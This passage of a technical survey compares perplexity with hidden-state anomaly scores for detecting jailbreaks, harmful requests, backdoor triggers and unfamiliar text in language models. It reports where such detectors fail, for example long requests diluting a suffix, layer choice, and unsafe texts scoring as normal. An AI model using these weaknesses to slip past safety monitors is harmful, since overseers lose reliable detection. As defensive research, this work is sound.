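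Min and colleagues also tested harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. The method flagged 27% of them on Llama-3-8B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model. They interpret the higher rate as a sign that the larger model distinguishes harmful content. But the 200 examples were ordinary instructions, so the method could also have flagged the harmful requests because their subject matter was unfamiliar. Either way, a high detection rate on Qwen2.5-14B is weak evidence that the jailbreak wording itself looks unusual inside the model.

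The 200 examples also have to resemble the prompts the model will receive. A general set of instructions did not work as a reference for an email assistant or for questions about code.

### Sparse features and FreqMask-KM

A different response to having too many dimensions is to rewrite the hidden state so that most of its numbers are zero. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that does this. It turns a hidden state h into a longer list of features z, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

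z = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises active features, meaning those above zero. This produces a short list of active features that still describes the hidden state fairly well. For LLaMA3-8B, Chen and colleagues turned the 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features, of which about 66 were active on average.

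They reasoned that similar texts would share most of their active features, so each neighbourhood of the reference set would be much simpler than the whole. Measurements on LLaMA3-8B supported this. Capturing 90% of the variation took 72 directions across all the features, but only 22 within a typical cluster, using the 400 features most often active there.

Their simplest method, FreqMask-KM, works as follows:

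1. Record one hidden state for each text in a safe reference set, and convert it to sparse features. Chen and colleagues had about 206,000 safe texts per model and used 80% of them for fitting.
2. Group the texts with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each text to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and moves each centre to the average of its texts, repeating until the groups settle. They used 100 clusters for LLaMA3-8B.
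3. Count how often each feature is active across the whole reference set and keep the most frequent ones, 400 for LLaMA3-8B. This list is the frequency mask.
4. For a new text, find the nearest cluster centre using all the features. The score is the sum of the absolute differences from that centre, using only the features in the mask.

Suppose there are four features, the mask keeps the first three, and the two cluster centres are (4, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 5, 1, 0). A new text with features (7, 0, 2, 3) is closer to the first centre, and its score is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The fourth feature is active in the new text and in neither centre, but it adds nothing to the score because the mask removes it.

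Leaving out rare features is strange for an anomaly detector, because a feature that is almost never active on normal text might be the best sign that something is wrong. Chen and colleagues found that safe and unsafe texts in the same cluster mostly activate the same features, but at different strengths. However, they measured this only for features in the mask, so the comparison can't show whether the rare features carry useful information.

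They tested the method on requests for harmful content, on hateful language, and on adversarial attacks from eight sources. The table gives the average AUROC over these three categories. Their learned-mask method, an alternative that takes more compute, trains a separate mask for each cluster and scores a text by how badly the autoencoder reconstructs it.

| Model | FreqMask-KM | Learned mask | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | Supervised probe |
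|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.972 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.861 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.780 | 0.982 |

Among the methods that don't use unsafe training examples, FreqMask-KM does best on LLaMA3-8B and Ministral, but not on any of the other four models. On Gemma it does worse than plain Mahalanobis distance. The probe beats every other method on all six models, though it was trained on labelled examples of the same kinds of unsafe text that appear in the test.

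The probe's lead over the other two methods is larger in detection rate than in AUROC. At a 5% false positive rate on LLaMA3-8B, the probe caught 90.5% of unsafe texts, FreqMask-KM caught 45.7%, and Mahalanobis distance caught 40.9%.

The results also give only partial support to the theory behind the method. Removing the mask left the AUROC at 0.937 on LLaMA3-8B, but lowered it by 0.119 on GPT-oss and 0.090 on Gemma. Giving each cluster its own frequency mask should have helped if the relevant features differ between neighbourhoods, but it lowered the average AUROC over the five larger models from 0.904 to 0.790.

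Replacing the sum of differences with a Mahalanobis distance inside each cluster didn't help much either. It lowered the AUROC from 0.937 to 0.848 on LLaMA3-8B and raised it only on GPT-oss and Gemma, by about 0.01 and 0.02. Of the corrections for narrow directions that the researchers tried, the strongest usually worked best, which fits their explanation that each cluster had too few texts for a reliable covariance matrix.

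Two features of the experiment limit what it says about prompts. The hidden state came from the last token of the model's own reply, so the score reflects how the model responded as well as what the prompt contained. And although fitting the method needs no unsafe texts, Chen and colleagues chose the number of clusters and the size of the mask by AUROC, which does need them. That choice can matter a great deal. With the mask size fixed, FreqMask-KM scored 0.914 on Ministral with 50 clusters, but 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100. (They tuned the competing methods by AUROC as well.)

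The scores also depend on which harmless texts the reference set includes. When the researchers added two new kinds of harmless text to the test, the AUROC on LLaMA3-8B was only 0.712. On Qwen2-1.5B it was 0.265, which means the detector usually rated unsafe texts as more normal than harmless ones.

Part of the problem is that a single threshold doesn't suit every cluster. On LLaMA3-8B, a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe texts overall flagged none in 71 of the 98 clusters with enough texts to check, and more than half in another seven. Chen and colleagues rescaled the scores in each cluster using labels for 1% of the unsafe texts and 1% of the new harmless ones, which raised the AUROC to at least 0.962 on every model. But 1% of the unsafe texts is about 3,100 examples, and the new harmless texts in the test came from the same two sources as the labelled ones. The result therefore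 shows that a developer can repair the detector for a known kind of harmless text, which is easier than preparing it for an unknown kind.

### Sensitivity to layer and token

The same method can give very different results at different layers. Chen and colleagues repeated their test on adversarial attacks at several layers of LLaMA3-8B, training a new sparse autoencoder for each. FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.799 at layer 24, 0.956 at layer 25 and 0.785 at layer 28. On Gemma, it had an AUROC of 0.963 at layer 12 and 0.828 at layer 25, the layer used in their main results.

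The jump between layers 24 and 25 is suspiciously large, since hidden states usually change gradually from one layer to the next. Some of the jump may come from the new autoencoder or the clustering. The researchers also kept the number of clusters and the mask size they had chosen for layer 25, which may have favoured that layer.

Min and colleagues also found no single best layer when they tested backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted during training that a trigger in the prompt sets off. Across 14 backdoors in Llama-3-8B, the most informative layer ranged from 3 to 29. Jailbreaks were most visible up to layer 5, and malicious instructions hidden in other text were most visible between layers 9 and 25. Their method therefore combines all the layers, though this can dilute a strong signal from one of them. For example, a backdoor in Qwen2.5-14B was almost perfectly detectable at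 its best layer, with an AUROC of 0.989, but 10% of the attacks still got past the combined score.

The choice of tokens can matter as much. For the CNN and Daily Mail articles, Ren and colleagues' plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.651 when they averaged hidden states over the article and 0.944 when they averaged over the model's summary. They suggest that a bad summary, such as one that repeats itself, looks very different from the human-written summaries in the reference set. In translation, relative-distance scores from the input usually did at least as well as those from the output.

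Averaging hidden states over a prompt also lets a long request dilute a short suffix, as it does with perplexity. Using the last token's hidden state avoids this when the suffix comes at the end, but an odd passage near the start of a long prompt may have little effect on that state.

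## Why the two scores can differ

Suppose the surface score were also a Mahalanobis distance, computed from surface features such as a prompt's length and the average rarity of its tokens. Under certain conditions it would equal the internal score for every prompt, so the two scores could differ only if at least one of those conditions failed.

### When the two distances are equal

Let x be the list of surface features, with mean μ and covariance Σ in the reference set. Suppose the model computes its hidden state as

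h = Ax + c

where A is an invertible matrix, meaning that one can always work back from h to x. Such a model can stretch, rotate and shift the features, but it can't discard any of them or multiply them together.

The reference set's hidden states then have mean Aμ + c and covariance AΣAᵀ. Putting these into the formula for the squared distance gives

d(h)² = [A(x − μ)]ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ [A(x − μ)]

= (x − μ)ᵀ Aᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹ Σ⁻¹ A⁻¹A (x − μ)

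= (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) = d(x)²

Each A cancels with its inverse, so the score does not change. For example, if length is the only feature and reference prompts average 20 tokens with a standard deviation of 5, a 35-token prompt is 3 standard deviations above the mean. If a model stores twice the length plus 7, the mean becomes 47, the standard deviation becomes 10, and this prompt's value becomes 77, which is still 3 standard deviations above the mean.

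So if the two scores disagree, at least one of these things must be true:

- The hidden state leaves out some surface features, or contains information that the surface features leave out.
- The model combines the features in a nonlinear way.
- The experimenter pools the hidden states of many tokens into one.
- The two scores use different reference sets.
- The surface score isn't a distance at all. Perplexity, for example, is not.

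The remedies for small reference sets can also make the two scores differ. Shrinkage, the diagonal distance and adding a constant to every variance all depend on the coordinates, so the result can change when A rotates or stretches them.

### Two toy models

Two toy models illustrate how far apart the scores can get, though neither is meant to represent a transformer, the kind of network behind most chat models. Each prompt has two independent surface features, a and b, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One model keeps only b, and the other computes the product ab, which also has mean 0 and variance 1.

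| Prompt (a, b) | Surface distance | Internal distance, keeping only b | Internal distance, computing ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0.5) | 6.02 | 0.5 | 3 |
| (2.5, 2.5) | 3.54 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The prompt (6, 0.5) is very odd on the surface, but the model that keeps only b discards a, the feature that makes the prompt odd. The prompt (2.5, 2.5) is only moderately odd on each feature. It becomes extreme in the model that computes ab, because the product of the two values is large.

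The prompt is rarer inside the model than on the surface, but the distance of 6.25 somewhat exaggerates the difference. If a and b both follow bell curves, about one prompt in 520 has a surface distance of 3.54 or more, and about one in 1,800 has a product at least 6.25 from zero. A bell curve fitted to the products would wrongly put the odds of such a product at about one in 2.4 billion, because products have many more extreme values than a bell curve predicts.

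### Do real models lose information?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. The proof covers standard models that process text from left to right, with randomly chosen starting weights and ordinary training. The researchers also compared the last-token hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no identical pair in any model they tested.

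They then reconstructed 100 prompts without error from the hidden states at every position of one layer in GPT-2. Each prompt was 20 tokens long, and some were made of random tokens.

So while the toy model deletes the feature a, a real model keeps such differences but can make them very small. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

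An exact Mahalanobis distance rescales every direction, so shrinking one direction doesn't change it. Suppose a toy model multiplies a by 0.01 and leaves b alone. The prompt (6, 0.5) becomes (0.06, 0.5), and its distance is still 6.02. But if the experimenter adds 0.01 to both variances to stabilise the estimate, the distance falls to 0.78, and the prompt no longer looks unusual even though the model has kept the information that distinguishes it.

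von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, measured how strongly real models compress differences. For LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, he divided the distance between two prompts' last hidden states by the number of positions at which their tokens differ. For the most compressed pairs, this ratio fell substantially as prompts got longer. Part of the fall may be simple arithmetic, since longer prompts can differ in more positions. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distances in GPT-2 levelled off with length and did not shrink towards zero.

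Rounding can destroy information. When von Strauss rounded hidden states to 4 bits, a modest number of different prompts ended up with identical states, mostly in the deeper layers. He found no collisions at 8 bits or at full precision.

### Keeping everything but changing the order

Even a model that loses nothing can change which prompts look unusual. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show this using a standard formula. If an invertible function f turns a single number x into f(x), the probability density becomes

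p(f(x)) = p(x) ÷ |f′(x)|

where |f′(x)| is how much f stretches the line around x. Stretching spreads the nearby points out, which lowers the density.

Suppose prompt P has a density of 0.4 and prompt Q has a density of 0.1, so Q is more unusual. If f stretches the line by a factor of 8 around P but doesn't stretch it around Q, P's density falls to 0.05 and Q's stays at 0.1, so P is now more unusual. A linear function can't reverse the order this way because it stretches every part of the line equally.

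Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, some invertible function can give the points almost any chosen densities. An anomaly detector with perfect knowledge of the density could therefore rank the same items in opposite orders, depending on how they are represented. The functions in the proofs are constructed to produce such effects, so the result shows only that nothing guarantees a trained language model will preserve the order, not that such models often reverse it.

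They also point out that the ratio of two densities avoids this problem, because the same stretching factor divides both and cancels. That is a good argument for relative Mahalanobis distance, which estimates the logarithm of such a ratio by subtracting a background distance. But the factor cancels exactly only for the true densities, and relative Mahalanobis distance uses two fitted bell curves, which may fit badly after a nonlinear change.

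### Pooling and reference sets

The proof that different prompts have different hidden states applies to the last token, not to an average over all the tokens. Unusual hidden states can cancel out in an average. For example, if 0 is normal and two tokens have hidden states of 5 and −5, both are unusual but their average is normal.

Averaging can also make a normal prompt look odd because of its length. Suppose token states are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their average then has a standard deviation of 0.1 over 100 tokens and 0.5 over 4 tokens. If every reference text has 100 tokens, an ordinary 4-token prompt will often be 5 reference standard deviations from the mean. Real token states are not independent, so the true effect is probably smaller. This effect is separate from dilution, where averaging over a long request makes a short suffix hard to detect.

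The two scores also rarely use the same reference set. The model that computes perplexity may have learned from billions of web pages, while an internal score often relies on a few hundred or a few thousand texts. A snippet of Python is ordinary on the web but unusual among 10,000 requests for recipes.

### Grading steps and grading a location

Perplexity measures how unlikely each token is compared with the others that could have followed the same context. An internal score instead measures whether the model's hidden state is in a region that normal texts reach.

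A prompt can have unusual hidden states even when most of its tokens are predictable. Once the first few lines of a Finnish tax form have established the language and the kind of document, a multilingual model may predict the rest easily, but its hidden states could still be far from those of English chat. A prompt with surprising tokens can also end up with ordinary hidden states. If a customer's complaint includes a random order number and each digit is a token, those digits have an average surprisal of at least 2.3 nats, but the complaint probably ends up with hidden states near those of other complaints about orders.

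Ren and colleagues' translation model provides some evidence for the predictable-steps case. They compared its translations of ordinary test sentences with its translations of texts about computing and of film subtitles:

| Source of the text | AUROC of perplexity | AUROC of relative Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 0.343 | 0.951 |
| Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.959 |

Both scores come from the same translations by the same model. The translations of the unfamiliar texts were more predictable to the model than those of the familiar texts, but their hidden states were clearly separate from those of the familiar texts. This shows that the two kinds of score can differ this much, but it doesn't show how often they do so on prompts.

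The scores also differ in how they respond to relabelling. Stretching a space changes the densities in it, because a density measures probability per unit of space. A prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens with its own probability, which doesn't change when the sequences are relabelled. But Le Lan and Dinh note that how a tokenizer splits text is a similarly arbitrary choice that affects the probabilities.

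### Noise or lack of data?

Researchers often distinguish two kinds of model uncertainty. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the part that comes from randomness in the process itself, which more data can't remove. The outcome of a fair coin flip is uncertain in this way. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it, as with a question about an obscure village.

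*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes some detectors that treat improbable tokens, measured by perplexity, as a sign of noise (aleatoric uncertainty) and distant hidden states, measured by Mahalanobis distance, as a sign of a lack of training data (epistemic uncertainty). These detectors convert both scores to percentiles and average them.

The best support comes from image classifiers. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) reports that as the training set grew, test images moved into denser regions of the classifier's internal features, as one would expect if low density reflects missing data. The entropy of the classifier's output stayed about the same, as one would expect if entropy reflects noise.

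This reading fits perplexity less well, because perplexity depends on surprisal and not on entropy. If q is the true distribution of the next token and p is the model's, then

average surprisal = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q), the entropy of the true distribution, is pure noise. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how wrong the model is. Suppose ten names are equally likely after "My name is". A model that gives each a probability of one in 10 has an average surprisal of 2.3. A model that gives each one in 100, and the rest to names that never occur, has an average surprisal of 4.6. Half of that is noise and half comes from what the model hasn't learned, and perplexity can't distinguish the two. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes variation in a model's outputs as a mixture of the two.

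Internal distance is hard to interpret for a different reason, because it depends on the reference set. In the image experiments, the reference set was the training set itself, so distance from it gave some indication of missing training data. A chat model's reference set is a tiny sample that the experimenter picked after training. Adding 20 Swahili samples to Feng and colleagues' set removed most of the false alarms on Swahili, though the guard model had learned nothing new about the language.

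The image method also depends on a constraint during training. According to *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for measuring uncertainty, this constraint keeps the model's features approximately bi-Lipschitz. The distance between two inputs can then grow or shrink only within fixed limits as they pass through the network. Developers of chat models don't normally impose this constraint, and von Strauss's measurements suggest that some differences between prompts shrink a great deal. For chat models, it is safer to interpret a large distance as a sign that the prompt is unlike the reference set than as a sign that the model lacks data about it.

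### The most probable text is not a typical one

Both scores treat a low value as a sign that a text is normal, but an unusual input can score even lower than a normal one. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained models to estimate the probability of photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. One model assigned the animals and vehicles an average surprisal of 3.46 bits per colour value, but the house numbers only 2.39, which means it rated the unfamiliar kind of photograph as more probable. Images of a single flat colour had the lowest surprisal, at 0.59.

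According to the researchers, this happens because the house numbers have roughly the same average colours as the other photographs but vary less, so they "sit inside" them. The same can happen with Mahalanobis distance. If every feature has a variance of 1 in the reference set, normal texts have an average squared distance of 1 per dimension. An unfamiliar group with the same mean and a variance of 0.5 averages 0.5, so it looks more normal than normal texts do. The row of exclamation marks in Alon and Kamfonas's test is a similar case for perplexity.

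*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) gives a geometric explanation. A bell curve in many dimensions is densest at its mean, but almost none of its samples are near the mean because there is so much more space further out. In a standard bell curve with d dimensions, nearly all samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √d from the mean. With 4,096 dimensions, √d is 64, and about 95% of samples lie at distances between 62.6 and 65.4. A sample at a distance of 10 would look very normal by its Mahalanobis score, even though normal samples essentially never land that close to the mean.

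*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) found this shell in language data. The researchers used a separate embedding model to turn each of 10,000 safe instructions into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The vectors' distances from the mean closely followed the curve that the theory predicts. An ordinary one-sided Mahalanobis distance still separated these texts from 2,000 toxic ones with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for straight-line distance. So in this test the toxic texts mostly lay too far from the mean rather than too close to it.

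The 2019 remedy is to flag a batch of inputs if its average surprisal is either too high or too low:

|average surprisal − expected surprisal| > ε

where ε is a threshold set from normal data. On prompts, this would flag the exclamation marks as well as the gibberish. But an average can look typical by accident. If normal text averages 3 per token, a prompt that is half boilerplate at 1 and half gibberish at 5 also averages 3. The test can also miss an unfamiliar group whose typical texts fall within the normal range. And Le Lan and Dinh show that typicality depends on the choice of representation too, so checking for it in the text and checking for it in the hidden states can give different answers.

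### What fine-tuning keeps

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a narrower task, can change which differences between texts are easy to detect in the hidden states. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, tested this with RoBERTa, a small model that fills in masked words. Some of the unfamiliar texts they used had a new style or source but the same labels, such as long film reviews when the normal ones were short. Others had a new meaning, such as a type of request the classifier had never seen.

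| Score | AUROC for new style or source | AUROC for new meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, original RoBERTa | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Perplexity, GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Fine-tuning made inputs with new meanings easier to detect and inputs in new styles harder to detect. The length of a review doesn't help a classifier sort it as positive or negative, so training can weaken the information about length. Nearest-neighbour distance showed the same pattern, which suggests that the cause was a change in the features rather than the Mahalanobis formula.

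To check this explanation, Chen, Yang and colleagues trained probes at several points during fine-tuning. One probe predicted a sentence's length, and another predicted whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words. Both became less accurate as fine-tuning went on, and the detector got worse at telling long reviews from short ones. This is only a correlation, but a second test also supports the explanation. The researchers tried three ways of fine-tuning that should preserve more of the original features. With thresholds that accepted 95% of normal texts, the original model missed 30% of the texts with a new style or source, and the ordinary fine-tuned model missed 81%. The best of the three alternatives missed 60%, so it preserved only part of the lost signal.

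Perplexity did worse than the original model's hidden states even on changes of style and source, which one might expect a surface score to detect best. Length may be part of the reason. The short reviews averaged 19 tokens and the long ones 230, but perplexity is an average per token, so it mostly ignores this difference, which an internal score can pick up.

These results may not carry over fully to chat models. A sentiment classifier only has to produce one of two labels, while a chat model has to write in many styles and at suitable lengths, so its fine-tuning probably preserves more information about style. Fine-tuning should still strengthen the differences between prompts that matter for the model's replies, such as whether to refuse a request. A prompt's internal score could then change after fine-tuning, while its perplexity under a separate model such as GPT-2 would stay the same.

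## How far the scores agree on ordinary and ungrammatical text

Surface and internal scores often agree on natural text, though they need not. They agree most on rare words and wrong word forms, and least on well-formed sentences that describe something implausible. For whole documents, agreement also depends on the model and on how the experimenter combines the tokens' hidden states.

### Rare words

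In some older models, a token's rarity correlates closely with an internal score from the lower layers. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet in *How is BERT surprised?*. These are twelve-layer models from around 2019, and none is a chat model. BERT and RoBERTa learned by filling in masked words, so their hidden states draw on the words after a token as well as those before it.

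The researchers ran 1,000 sentences of British English through each model. The sentences averaged 15 tokens, so each layer produced about 15,000 hidden states of 768 numbers each. They fitted one bell curve to each layer's hidden states and used it to score new tokens. These scores rank tokens in the same order as Mahalanobis distance. A sentence's score was the sum of its tokens' scores.

They then scored the tokens in 5,000 other sentences and compared each score with the token's frequency. The correlation was high in the lower layers, where common tokens were near the centre of the bell curve and rare ones were near its edge. It weakened in the higher layers. A small correlation remained at the last layer of BERT and RoBERTa, but it disappeared in XLNet.

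The pattern in the lower layers arises because rare tokens occupy a different region from common ones, and common tokens dominate the reference set, so the bell curve fits the common tokens' region best. Li and colleagues couldn't explain why the correlation weakens in the higher layers. In two-dimensional plots of RoBERTa's hidden states, rare tokens still occupy their own region at layer 10, so the model probably still distinguishes them from common ones there.

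An internal score from a low layer may therefore partly duplicate a word count, which is much cheaper to compute.

### Grammar, meaning and common sense

Common words can also make an odd sentence if they don't fit together. Li and colleagues tested this with twelve sets of sentence pairs. Each pair has a normal sentence and an odd one, and in all but one set they differ by a single word. Nine of the sets come from experiments on human language processing, whose designers control for influences such as word frequency. The odd sentences contain three kinds of error:

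- An inflection error uses the wrong form of a word, as in "The cats won't eating the food".
- A semantic error gives a verb a subject or object that it can't take, as in "The cats won't bake the food".
- A commonsense error describes something possible but implausible, as in "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime".

For each layer, the researchers measured how much higher the odd sentences scored:

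gap = mean of (odd score − normal score) ÷ standard deviation of (odd score − normal score)

Suppose the odd sentences in a set score 20 points higher on average than the ordinary sentences they are paired with, and the standard deviation of the difference is 40. The gap is 20 divided by 40, or 0.5. If the differences follow a bell curve, the odd sentence scores higher in about 69% of pairs.

In RoBERTa, inflection errors produced a clear gap from layers 3 and 4 on. Most semantic errors did so only from about layer 9, and commonsense errors produced almost no gap at any layer. A detector using layer 5 would therefore tend to flag "eating" but not "bake", although both errors are in the same position.

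One set of sentences with semantic errors, such as "The pilot amazed the airplane", breaks this pattern because the errors registered in the early layers, as inflection errors do. Li and colleagues accept that the real distinction may not be between grammar and meaning. They note a similar history in brain research, where early studies linked one electrical response to semantic errors and another to grammatical ones, and later experiments found exceptions.

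The pattern also differs between models. Li and colleagues report that only inflection errors showed up in BERT and XLNet. Their accuracy figures for BERT are slightly better than that summary suggests, since its internal score identified the odd sentence more often than chance in three of the five semantic sets, with accuracies of 0.644 to 0.727.

### The same errors by word probability

Li and colleagues also tested a surface score from the same models. They replaced the word that differs with a blank and checked whether the model gave the normal word a higher probability than the odd one. This score resembles surprisal, except that BERT and RoBERTa can also use the words after the blank.

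The table gives the share of pairs that each method ordered correctly using RoBERTa. The internal score comes from layer 11, which did best on a larger collection of grammar tests. An asterisk marks results no better than chance.

| Kind of error | Example | Internal score | Word probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" | 0.971 | 0.957 |
| Inflection | "Craig explored that grocery stores" | 0.983 | 0.999 |
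| Inflection | "The cats won't eating the food" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Semantic | "Amanda was respected by some picture" | 0.767 | 0.754 |
| Semantic | "The pilot amazed the airplane" | 0.932 | 0.955 |
| Semantic | "Corey's hamster entertained a nearby backpack" | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Semantic | "The cats won't bake the food" | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Semantic | The plane "laughed on the runway" | 0.906 | 0.981 |
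| Commonsense | "Corey's hamster lifted a nearby backpack" | 0.750 | 0.450* |
| Commonsense | A chess player is "really good at monopoly" | 0.583* | 0.875 |
| Commonsense | "which waitress the customer had served" | 0.432* | not tested |
| Commonsense | "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs" | 0.485* | 0.939 |

The two scores nearly tie on inflection errors. Word probability is usually somewhat better on semantic errors, and it is far better on two of the commonsense sets. The sheriffs set is the clearest case because it is the largest commonsense set, with 120 pairs, and BERT gives almost the same result (0.470 against 0.924).

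The test set with the hamster that lifts a backpack is an exception in both columns. The internal score beat chance on it, although commonsense errors were not expected to affect that score, while word probability did not beat chance. The internal score's success could easily be luck, because the set has at most 30 pairs and is one of twelve tests of that score on commonsense errors across the three models. Word probability may have failed because even the normal sentences in the set describe fairly unlikely events.

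BERT's scores can also disagree on semantic errors. On sentences like the one about the laughing plane, its word probabilities were right for every pair, but its internal score was right for only 52.8% of them.

A model computes its probabilities from its hidden states, so those states must contain some information about what is plausible. Their distance from the centre of normal text doesn't reflect this information, perhaps because "sheriffs" is an ordinary noun in an ordinary position, so its hidden state can be typical even though the word is improbable there.

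The comparison isn't perfectly fair to the internal score, though. Word probability is measured only at the word that changed, while the internal score is summed over every token in the sentence, including many that the error hardly affects. When Li and colleagues used only the highest-scoring token instead, RoBERTa's accuracy on the larger grammar collection fell from 0.830 to 0.773.

Across all 67,000 pairs in that collection, the two kinds of score are about equally good. RoBERTa's internal score was 0.830, close to the 0.801 that other researchers had obtained from GPT-2's probabilities. A larger version of RoBERTa reached 0.865 with probabilities.

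The internal score's accuracy depended on how the researchers modeled normal text. Ignoring the correlations between a hidden state's numbers lowered accuracy to 0.755, which suggests that a grammatical error often produces an unusual combination of values rather than one extreme value. The choice of reference texts mattered less, with an accuracy of 0.840 using sentences from fiction and 0.795 using transcribed speech.

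### Texts from unfamiliar sources

A text can also be unusual because all of it comes from a new source. Ren and colleagues tested this case on their news summariser and their translation model. As before, their perplexity is that of the summary or translation the model writes, not of the text it receives.

The table lists their results next to each collection's n-gram overlap with the training data, a surface measure of the text. The overlap, averaged over sequences of one to four words, was 7.3% for unseen BBC articles. The other columns give the AUROC for distinguishing each collection from BBC articles.

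| Source | N-gram overlap | Perplexity of the summary | Relative Mahalanobis, article | Relative Mahalanobis, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 6.2% | 0.424 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| 38 other news publishers | 5.3% | 0.665 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 2.8% | 0.909 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 2.7% | 0.800 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Chat dialogues | 1.2% | 0.851 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

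The three measures rank the sources in much the same order. N-gram overlap and the internal score for the articles agree on nine of the ten pairs of sources, a Kendall correlation of 0.8. Perplexity and the internal score also agree on nine pairs.

Two scores can rank sources in the same order and still differ greatly in detection. Perplexity and the internal score both rank CNN and the Daily Mail as closest to the BBC, but only the internal score can distinguish their articles from the BBC's. A developer could use either score to find the strangest sources, but would need the internal score to catch slightly unfamiliar articles.

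The internal score can also reflect surface oddities within a single article. Ren and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and measured how much the score changed. In an article that contained tweets with emojis, removing the tweets lowered the score, while removing sentences from the main text raised it.

The agreement was much weaker in translation, where Ren and colleagues tested nine collections, or 36 pairs. N-gram overlap and relative Mahalanobis distance on the source sentences agreed on 27 pairs and disagreed on eight, with one tie, for a correlation of about 0.5. Perplexity and the distance agreed on 18 pairs and disagreed on 18, a correlation of exactly zero. (These are rough figures, since they compare whole collections and not single texts.)

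### Why every score missed the legal texts

The legal sentences in the translation test looked normal by both perplexity and relative distance. None of the nine scores in Ren and colleagues' main comparison could detect them. The best AUROC was 0.511, and most were below 0.5.

The legal texts' overlap with the training data went beyond single words. Over sequences of one to four words, the overlap was 7.7%, close to the 8.3% for held-out sentences from the training source. The next closest collection had 5.1%.

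The model also translated the legal sentences better than the held-out sentences, scoring 0.781 against 0.674 on an automatic measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 1. It did worst on passages from the Koran, which scored 0.491. These passages shared far fewer sequences with the training data, and the internal score detected them easily.

In 31 of the 36 possible pairs among the nine collections, the model produced worse translations for the collection with the greater internal distance. Judged by translation quality, the internal score correctly classed the legal texts as normal.

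### The same test with another translation model

In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) repeated most of these tests and found that the scores agreed much more closely in translation. They trained their own translation model on the same English and French data and tested it on eight of the nine collections. The table compares the AUROCs for perplexity and plain Mahalanobis distance, which both groups report. Perplexity is again computed on the translation, and the distance uses the source sentence.

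| Source | Perplexity, Ren | Perplexity, Hofmann | Mahalanobis, Ren | Mahalanobis, Hofmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 0.343 | 0.913 | 0.828 | 0.933 |
| Film subtitles | 0.359 | 0.913 | 0.900 | 0.873 |
| Koran | 0.657 | 0.718 | 0.737 | 0.745 |
| Medical | 0.363 | 0.731 | 0.704 | 0.786 |
| Legal | 0.392 | 0.451 | 0.511 | 0.605 |
| News, 2014 | 0.570 | 0.592 | 0.534 | 0.491 |
| News discussions, development set | 0.496 | 0.728 | 0.671 | 0.620 |
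| News discussions, test set | 0.494 | 0.734 | 0.670 | 0.624 |

The two studies have fairly similar Mahalanobis results but different perplexity results. Perplexity was clearly worse than guessing at detecting computing texts in Ren and colleagues' study, but detected them easily in the newer one. The correlation between the two scores' orderings was −0.29 in Ren and colleagues' results and 0.71 in the newer ones.

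Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity works better for translation than for summarising because a sentence has few good translations, while an article has many good summaries. When acceptable outputs vary less, high perplexity is more likely to mean that something is wrong. This could explain the difference in their own tests, but not why perplexity failed on the same translation task in the earlier study.

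The difference may come from training. Ren and colleagues trained their model for 2 million steps, twenty times as many as the newer model, and used a different training algorithm. The cause remains unclear without a test that varies these choices one at a time. Whatever the cause, the earlier result that unfamiliar texts have predictable translations now looks specific to one model.

The legal texts remained difficult. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.451 on them, and the best score that used no outside examples reached only 0.650.

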